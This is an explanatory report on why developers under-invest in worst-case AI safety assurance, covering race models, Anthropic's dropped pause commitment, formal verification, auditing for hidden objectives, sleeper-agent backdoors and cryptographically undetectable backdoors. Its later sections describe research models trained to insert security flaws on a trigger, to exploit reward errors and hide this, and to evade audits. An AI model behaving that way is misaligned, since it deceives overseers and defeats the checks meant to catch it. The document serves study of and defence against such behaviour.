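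None of these figures measures the alignment tax of worst-case assurance. That tax is unknown, because nobody has a method that gives such assurance for a large language model. The Alignment Research Center hopes to only double the computing used in training, but this depends on conjectures it has not proved. If assurance turned out to be possible only for narrow tasks, the performance tax on a general-purpose model would be enormous. Waiting could be an even greater disadvantage. If a developer released nothing new for 36 months, its rivals' models would, at the latest pace, double in capability ten times and become about a thousand times as capable as when it stopped.

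### What a company would pay for

Suppose stronger assurance lowers the probability of a catastrophe by r, and the catastrophe would do H dollars of harm, of which the company would bear a fraction f. The assurance costs C to develop and run, and the company loses B in business to rivals that do without it. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will pay for the assurance if

f·r·H > C + B

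In this illustrative example, a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. Cheaper methods leave a 2% chance of it and stronger assurance leaves 0.5%, so r is 1.5 percentage points and the assurance prevents $15 billion of expected harm. It costs $2 billion, and the company would lose another $4 billion of business. The company is worth $200 billion and cannot lose more than that, so it bears at most a fifth of the harm, and the assurance saves it at most $3 billion in expectation. That is less than the $6 billion it would give up, so it keeps the cheaper methods, although society would have gained an expected $15 billion from a measure that costs $2 billion.

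If every rival had to provide the same assurance, B would fall to zero. The company would then save $3 billion by spending $2 billion, so it would pay even if its values and its view of the risk stayed the same. Without such a rule, paying would make sense only if the company bore more than 40% of the harm.

The company's incentive falls furthest short of the benefit to society for the worst disasters. If the harm in the example were $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the assurance would be worth ten times as much to society, but the company could still lose only its $200 billion, so its expected saving would still be $3 billion.

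Customers who leave may go to a supplier with a more dangerous model. If this shifts $5 billion of expected harm to that supplier, the assurance prevents only $10 billion of harm, which is still well worth the $2 billion cost. But if a company withdrew and equally dangerous rivals took over the whole market, its withdrawal would prevent no harm.

Executives consider more than this formula when they decide. They care about their staff, their reputations and other people, and a global catastrophe would hurt them in ways that the value of their shares doesn't capture. A company whose leaders take such losses seriously acts as though f were larger. But it still has to pay C + B, and those costs are more certain and come sooner than the harm.

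### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple model to work out how far competition would lower safety in a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

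A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. All choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more than losing, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

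s = μ/(e·n)

or at total safety if this formula gives more than 1. With more rivals or more enmity, teams take fewer precautions. They take more when μ is large, because differences in capability then decide the race and skimping on safety gains little.

The table applies the model's formulas to a case where e = 1 and μ = 2, so capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

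| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

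Surprisingly, information adds to the danger. When every team's capability is public, the leader can see how close the second team is and takes just enough risk to stay ahead, which is a lot of risk in a close race. Today's developers publish benchmark scores with every release, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build.

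The model assumes that everyone chooses once, that the winner takes everything and that safety can only slow a team down. It leaves out customers who prefer the more reliable product and companies that watch their rivals and respond, so its percentages are not forecasts.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) do let firms respond. Two firms keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good, and the more advanced technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. While the risk is small, each firm continues whatever the other does, for instance when another month of development would raise its profits by 3% and carry a 1% risk of disaster. Once the risk outweighs the gain, each firm wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too. Two chief executives took a similar position at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would favour a pause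 if every competitor paused, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed.

If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the time the risk begins to outweigh the gain. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. They always do so when each thinks the other is probably a firm that never stops. When trust is moderate, finding out faster can do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

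The two models don't really contradict each other about information, because knowing how close a rival is encourages risk, while knowing that it has stopped makes stopping safer. An outside inspector who can confirm that a company has halted training is therefore probably more useful than one who publishes a ranking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the prospect of coming second removes the value of waiting, and firms race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

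### Switching costs and sunk costs

A developer may also keep its present methods because changing them is expensive. Most of the handwritten scenarios in Anthropic's automated audit would be little use in a mathematical proof. People who are good at inventing jailbreaks may know nothing about formal verification. A company that replaces its tests also cannot compare a new model with the last one unless it runs the old and new tests together for a while.

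Laws can make it harder to switch to a better method. Williams and Freund note that the companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. These laws mostly require a developer to write and publish its own framework, so they don't prevent it from adopting a better method. But the developer would have to rewrite its compliance documents, and it can satisfy much of the law by describing what it already does.

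All of these are future costs, and a sensible manager counts them. But no decision can recover money the company has already spent, so treating that money as a reason to continue is the sunk-cost error.

A hypothetical company has spent $300 million building its audits and pays $50 million a year to run them. A stronger method would cost $120 million next year and be worth an extra $100 million to the company. Switching would cost $70 million more than staying, which is less than the extra benefit, so the company should switch regardless of the $300 million already spent. If it also had to run the old audits for a year to compare results, switching would cost $120 million more and would no longer be worthwhile. An outsider who saw only that the company had kept its audits could not tell whether its managers had committed the sunk-cost fallacy or weighed the costs and benefits correctly.

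No leading AI developer seems to have published an estimate of what changing its safety methods would cost, and there seems to be no documented case of one keeping a method because of what it had already spent. The best evidence about switching costs is indirect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the text from which a model first learns, which needs no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general ability. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it fits their existing training process, but this is the researchers' judgement and they did not measure it.

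There is some evidence that organisations working on AI safety avoid the sunk-cost error. Anthropic replaced its first classifiers within about a year, ARIA cancelled an £18 million research effort shortly before its main phase, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up a goal it had pursued for years. But each organisation moved to something cheaper or more practical, so these cases don't show that a company would replace a cheap method that appears to work with an expensive one that guards against a failure nobody has seen.

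### The dropped pause commitment

For more than two years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appeared to commit the company to bearing the burden of safety measures whatever its rivals did. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the policy, the company would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

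The promise always had an exception. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It was in a footnote, and many people took the commitment to be binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

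On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. Semafor quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The company's main reason was a collective-action problem. Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the rest went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time its models became this capable. It now found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that its ambiguous test results made a weak case for action.

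Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the higher standards at all. Its example is SL5, the highest level in the research organisation RAND's scale for securing AI models against theft. SL5 is meant to stop priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. RAND calls it "currently not possible" and says it would probably require help from the national security community. The example slightly favours Anthropic's argument, because the next security standard in the company's old policy corresponded to SL4, one level lower.

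The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. For example, if a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal such a model, which would probably require security near SL4. Anthropic says it will promote the industry list but cannot commit to following it alone.

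Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors had none. Now it begins with weaker ones and will adopt the stricter ones if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

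Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but justifies the release will probably attract much less attention. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company believed its own warnings. They worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies. If the problem really is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

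On reflection, Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic dropping the promise. Anthropic could have kept it and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Williams and Freund prefer the honesty of dropping it. They also value the published list of safety goals and the new risk reports, which cover models used only inside the company, though Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

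The collective-action argument has merit, because a company that pauses alone loses a great deal and may reduce total risk very little if rivals are close behind. But every developer can make the same argument, and each one that does gives the others another reason to expect nobody will stop. Anthropic also acted in advance, since its policy says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that its old promise may never have been credible. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep it.

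### Employees' fears about unreleased models

Some evidence now suggests that people inside the companies think present methods are inadequate. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

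An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson said Anthropic had, for example, delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

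The sources are anonymous, and a couple of dozen people cannot show how common their view is in companies with thousands of staff. They also described a fear about what executives would do, which is weaker evidence than an actual decision by executives. Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause covered only general release, but it counts against the simplest version of the fear, at least for one company.

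### The race to the top

Competition can also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and ordinary market pressure then pushes others to copy it. Amodei's main example is hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

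The safeguards Anthropic activated in 2025 are good evidence for this. The company's policy led it to develop better classifiers, and Anthropic says it could afford them without help. Some competitors have since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and eleven companies besides Anthropic now have one. Anthropic also made classifiers cheaper for everyone by publishing a way to run them at about 1% extra cost. In the decision rule, the lower cost reduces C for every company, and B shrinks as rivals adopt the same protection.

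However, the practices that spread were ones a company could adopt without falling behind. A promise to pause, which could put a company behind its competitors, did not become a strong enough industry norm for Anthropic to keep it. Worst-case assurance is even harder to spread by example, because no company has a working version for others to copy. A weakened standard may also spread the same way a strong one does, as Williams and Freund fear. Amodei acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the field by staying ahead.

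In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that a company in this position can be trusted to set the rules. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since it did not lead him to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise any that get in its way.

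Karpf objects more generally that industries capture the people who are supposed to watch them. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, as supervisors do in some banks. But banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, has the same skills and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent.

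The comparison is too harsh on the evaluators' work so far, since METR has publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports. But Karpf is right about who has the power, because Anthropic chose to give METR access and decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see.

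## Adding worst-case assurance to a model already trained

If cost and competition delay worst-case assurance for long enough, a developer will have a dangerous model before it has the assurance. The developer would prefer to add the assurance to that model rather than train a replacement.

A worst-case claim needs a property, a set of conditions under which it should always hold, and an argument that covers every condition in the set. A developer can write down the property and the conditions at any time, but the argument is harder to make after training. Some arguments don't depend on the model. For example, a guarantee that no data leaves a sealed computer holds for any program running inside it. But an argument about what a model will do has to start from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and developers may not be able to learn enough from them.

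### Checking outputs instead of the model

The simplest option is to leave the model unchanged and check its outputs. A proof checker works the same way whichever model wrote the proof, so a developer can add one at any time.

Verified code works similarly. The model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and the guarantee is only as good as that specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input rules that program out, but still allows one that sorts the list correctly and also sends a copy to a stranger. Ammann adds that, in practice, people who receive a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system they are running.

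Models also produce code much faster than people have ever verified it. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Verifying that much code at the pace of the first seL4 proof would take about 37 person-years. Even if AI does that work, it can't supply a specification that nobody knows how to write, such as a formal definition of good medical advice. An agent's emails and purchases may also take effect before anyone could check them. Output checking can therefore make even an untrusted model useful for proofs and well-specified programs, but it offers almost no assurance when the same model is used as a general assistant.

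### Randomised smoothing

Developers can also add a guarantee to an existing classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Attackers can often change a classifier's answer by altering the input slightly. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee against such alterations for randomised smoothing. The method makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them and returns the most common answer.

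Suppose the noise added to each number in the input follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives its most common answer with probability p, which is more than one half. An attacker now moves the input by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The noisy copies of the altered input overlap heavily with those of the original, so the probability of the same answer can't fall very far. In the worst case it falls to

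Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The result stays above one half, and the answer stays the same, as long as r is less than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, R is about 1.16.

This is a worst-case argument because it covers infinitely many untested inputs and doesn't depend on how the classifier works. But the developer has to estimate p by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, so the largest radius the developer can certify is about 3.8σ.

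The classifier must also cope with noisy inputs, which most classifiers can't do unless they were trained on them. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that developers can add smoothing to an already trained image classifier by putting an existing noise-removal model in front of it. Without training either model further, they achieved a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet, a standard image collection, against alterations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5.

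The guarantee is very narrow, however. A typical ImageNet input contains 150,528 brightness values. If an attacker spreads a distance of 0.5 evenly over them, each changes by about 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Rotating the picture usually changes it by a distance much greater than 0.5. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer changes, so a wrong answer may be just as stable as a right one.

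Text has no exact equivalent of slight noise, but a related method can protect a filter that blocks harmful requests. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed deleting the last word-piece of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to some limit d, and blocking the prompt if the filter flags the full prompt or any shortened version. If the filter flags a harmful request, an attacker can't hide that request by adding a suffix of up to d pieces, because one of the versions checked is the request without the suffix. The guarantee requires d + 1 checks per prompt. An attacker can still rephrase the request so that the filter doesn't flag it.

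### Formal verification of trained networks

Formal verification analyses the network itself. Given a set of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, a verifier either finds an input in the set that produces such an output or proves that none exists. Much of this research concerns ReLU networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

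For a fixed choice of which units are on (positive) and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations, and the question is easy to answer. But n units can have up to 2^n on–off patterns. Each network in a well-known set for avoiding aircraft collisions has only 300 units, which allows about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. An algorithm that always solved it quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The argument shows how to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

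1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can add up these values for all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the puzzle is solved. Further units compute x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x between 0 and 1, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. This rules out false solutions that use fractions. Anyone who could always tell whether the network can reach the full total, with these extra values at zero, could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

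NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. Verifiers first calculate rough limits on what each unit can output. If these limits don't settle the question, verifiers split it into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, and calculate tighter limits for each. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up solved 56 fewer, and its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. AI may therefore shorten the engineering part of this research considerably.

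The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that verifiers had to decide whether small changes to some or all of an image's pixels could alter the label this network gave it. The networks closest in design to a language model are two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, which their designers had simplified for the competition. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as the image classifier and at least 13 million times as large as either transformer.

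Verification also works better if the developer planned for it. One set of problems came from six image classifiers that researchers had trained to make proofs possible. Even so, the winning tool did not finish 2,994 of the 60,000 questions within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each. One classifier labeled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 66.0% against tiny alterations. Another, trained to resist alterations four times as large, labeled only 57.2% correctly, with 35.5% certified. A developer that wants a provable network may therefore have to train a new one and accept a large loss of accuracy.

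The verifiers can be wrong. One otherwise strong tool gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers in 2026, and the organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that others can check. In 2025 they also found that rounding made some inputs violate a property on one kind of hardware but not on another, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold on the chip that runs the model.

Faster verifiers would still need a property to prove. For an image, "the label stays the same" is reasonable, but no property that simple captures safe behaviour by an assistant. The competition's main language task shows the difficulty. It includes a network of about 4,000 parameters that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier proves that the network gives the right answer everywhere in a box around a sentence and its known paraphrases. But a much larger language model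 first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers neither that model nor paraphrases outside the box. The designers suggest that small verified networks could screen the inputs to larger systems, which is more realistic than verifying the larger systems.

### Auditing for hidden objectives

Auditors stop demanding proof of safety and look instead for signs that a model has a harmful aim. In March 2025 a group at Anthropic led by Samuel Marks tested this approach. It trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four other teams, which did not know the model's objective, then tried to discover it. Three succeeded, using methods that included studying the model's internal activity and searching its training data. The fourth, which could send the model prompts but not see its weights or training data, failed.

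Anthropic calls the circumstances of this trial "relatively favorable". The model had learned about the scoring errors from synthetic documents, and the successful teams could search the training data that contained those documents. An auditor without access to the training data would have had a harder job.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. Its automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts, rather than with tools for examining internals. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and models better trained not to confess were harder still. The 2025 result therefore probably overstates how well the same methods would work on a model whose problem arose in some other way.

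Newer methods look more successful, at least on planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models and kept the seven that showed their hidden behaviour on more than half the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an unaltered model. Its method worked on all seven. Dropping the other six made the test cleaner, but the result covers only behaviours that known prompts reliably bring out.

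*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) looks for activity inside a model that can't be explained by the features it shares with a panel of other models. The study gave each of two models three hidden objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand. The unexplained activity was about 5 to 22 times stronger when a model was pursuing its objective than in matched controls, and suppressing it eliminated the behaviour without affecting the controls. But the study found this activity in conversations where the model was already promoting the dessert. Auditors would have no such conversations to study if a model waited for a rare opportunity to pursue its objective.

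Another approach is to train models to confess hidden objectives when questioned, as *Spilling the Beans* (2025) does with fine-tuning. The paper makes confessing harder by also giving the models a decoy objective that would explain any suspicious actions. However, the hidden objectives were written in the prompt, so each model had just read what it was supposed to reveal. A model may be unable to describe an objective that it acquired gradually in training.

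A developer can run any of these audits on a finished model, and learns something important if one finds a dangerous aim. If none does, the result is only typical-case evidence, because nobody has shown that every dangerous aim would leave a sign an audit could detect.

### Further training and rewinding

Further training may not fix a model that does badly in an audit. In the best-known demonstration of this, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models against prompts that provoked bad behaviour, the models got better at recognising the real trigger, so they looked safer while the hidden behaviour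 remained.

Those models are now old, and later results were less discouraging. In April 2024 Anthropic found that a very simple detector that read the models' internal activity could almost always identify when they were about to misbehave, though Anthropic warned that planted behaviours might be unusually easy to detect. In July Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training data ended, which is closer to how a real model might recognise that it was in use. Safety training removed this behaviour fairly well, at least in the modest-sized models they tested. So further training sometimes works, but a developer can't easily tell whether it has removed a hidden behaviour or only made it harder to trigger.

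Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint avoids some of this uncertainty, because the developer discards the weights that contain the problem, but the developer still has to know when the problem arose. If a test can detect the problem, and the problem persists once it appears, ten tests are enough to find where it began among a thousand checkpoints, since each test halves the range. If no test can detect it, the developer can only guess how far back to go. If the problem arose in the first stage of training, the developer would have to start almost from scratch. Anthropic accepts that even within fine-tuning, each attempt might mean discarding large parts of an expensive run. After retraining, the developer again has only typical-case evidence about the new model.

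### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Examining a finished model may also fail to reveal a backdoor, which is a change that makes the model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

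Their first method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and misbehaves only if it does. The attacker can add a signature to any input with a small change, but a tester without the key can't find an input on which the altered and original models differ. If a random input had a one in 2^128 chance of containing a valid signature, a tester who had tried a billion inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding one.

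Someone who could read the model's weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The second method prevents this for certain simple kinds of model by tampering with the random numbers that the training procedure uses. Even with the weights and those random numbers, no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from a clean one. So a developer that lets an untrusted contractor train its model can't count on later inspection to reveal what the contractor did.

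An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct the trigger rule if it enters training only through the labels on those examples. If training can learn the rule that way, a defender with the same kind of labelled examples can too. But the defender needs inputs known to set off the trigger, which may be very hard to get. A model that became misaligned in ordinary training presumably also learned its trigger from data, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody would have a labelled set of its triggers.

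### When defence is possible

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the defender an easier job than finding a trigger in advance. The defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, as a monitor would.

They define this as a game. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker produces an altered function that differs from f on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender gets either f with a random input or the altered function with its trigger. It sees a full description of the function it received and has to say which case it is in.

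With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible combination. The defender uses the suspect function to label a random sample of inputs small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs. It then learns a new function from these labels and checks whether it agrees with the suspect function on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

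According to the proof, the defender is wrong at most about 15·d·ε of the time, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If d is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, that is 1.5%. For a very large network, d could easily be a trillion, and the bound would be 1.5% only if the backdoor affected one input in 10^15. Ordinary testing can't realistically find failures much rarer than one in a billion, which leaves a wide range of frequencies at which neither testing nor this defence could be relied on to catch a backdoor.

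The method also takes impractically long to run. A defender with realistic computing power has an efficient defence if the function it is examining belongs to a class that is easy to learn from examples. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble the altered function until it looks the same as the original. Large neural networks can represent such circuits. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, but could plausibly produce a model that is obscure in a less formal way.

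Their most hopeful example is the decision tree, which puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. A random input has a 1 in 2^k chance of reaching a particular leaf that is k questions deep. To change the answer for very few inputs, the attacker generally has to use a deep leaf, so the defender can reject any input that takes too many questions. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million random inputs reach a leaf 30 questions deep. This defence needs no examples or learning, because it uses the structure of the function directly.

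Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well only while it sees signs of being in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because their defences rely on a randomly chosen trigger and nothing comparable restricts a misaligned model. They are also wary of defences that learn a new function, since a similar learning process produced the misalignment. A structural defence like the one for decision trees might transfer better, but they know of few such defences.

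They also note that a developer has an advantage over their hypothetical defender. In their proof, the attacker uses a secret key to build the scrambled function, and anyone with that key could easily recognise the trigger. A developer that observed all of training might similarly know enough to detect a trigger hidden in the finished weights.

### What to do before and during training

A developer can filter pretraining data only before training the model. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lost little or no unrelated ability and still resisted relearning the material after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of it. Their resistance was more than ten times what methods applied after training had achieved. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous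 information if someone put it in the prompt.

Filtering therefore comes close to a worst-case argument about what a model knows, because no prompt can bring out a fact that the model never learned and can't work out. Developers can list the documents that teach virology, but filtering is much harder to apply to misaligned goals because nobody knows which documents, if any, would teach a model to scheme.

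Developers also can't reliably recreate records of training afterwards, so saving checkpoints during training is safer than planning to rerun it. An Alignment Research Center researcher observes that the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce the game-playing system AlphaZero. A language model would also need its full training data, and a second run might not produce exactly the same model because large computing clusters don't always round numbers in the same way.

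ARC's estimators for rare failures would need the most detailed records, because the estimator is meant to receive each fact as the model learns it. For example, a model might learn that a new compound makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. An estimator without that fact could rate a plan to manufacture the compound as harmless. ARC doesn't yet know how to collect such facts, so a developer can't be sure what to record or whether its checkpoints are close enough together.

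Saving checkpoints is still a precaution that costs very little compared with training the model. A checkpoint of a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so a thousand checkpoints take up 2,000. At about $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost $40,000 a month, or several times that with the extra data for resuming training. Security may be the larger drawback, since every checkpoint is another copy that somebody could steal, possibly one from before the model learned to refuse dangerous requests.

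### What a late developer can still add

| Assurance | What it covers | Whether a developer can add it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs and code | Outputs with a formal specification | Yes |
| Randomised smoothing | Small alterations to a classifier's input | Yes |
| Formal verification | A stated set of inputs to a fairly small network | Sometimes, but it works better if training prepared for it |
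| Filtered training data | Prompts that don't supply the missing knowledge | No, it requires a new model |
| Proof that a model has no dangerous hidden aim | Every situation in which the aim could matter | Unknown |
| ARC's estimates of rare failures | A stated distribution of prompts | Unknown, and probably not without records of training |

The methods a developer can add late mostly protect a narrow task or a small component. The last two rows come closest to what a developer would want for a general-purpose model whose goals are in doubt, but no one has achieved either, even for a new model.

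Retraining also takes time, which the earlier timing example left out. In that example, a developer with a finished method had one month to spare. If the method works only on a new model that takes six months to train, the assurance arrives five months late.

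## Models already released, copied or at work

People usually keep using the old model while its developer trains a replacement. How much the developer can still change depends mainly on who has the weights. A developer that holds every copy can alter or withdraw the model, though this may harm customers, but it cannot alter or withdraw copies that other people hold. Even a model that never leaves the company may have written code, produced data and helped train a successor, and switching it off does not undo that work.

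### Hosted models

Most people use leading models through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can add a filter, replace the model with a retrained version or switch it off for everyone at once.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 for everybody, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

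The US government issued a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could bypass its safeguards and have it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) apologised to customers and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak.

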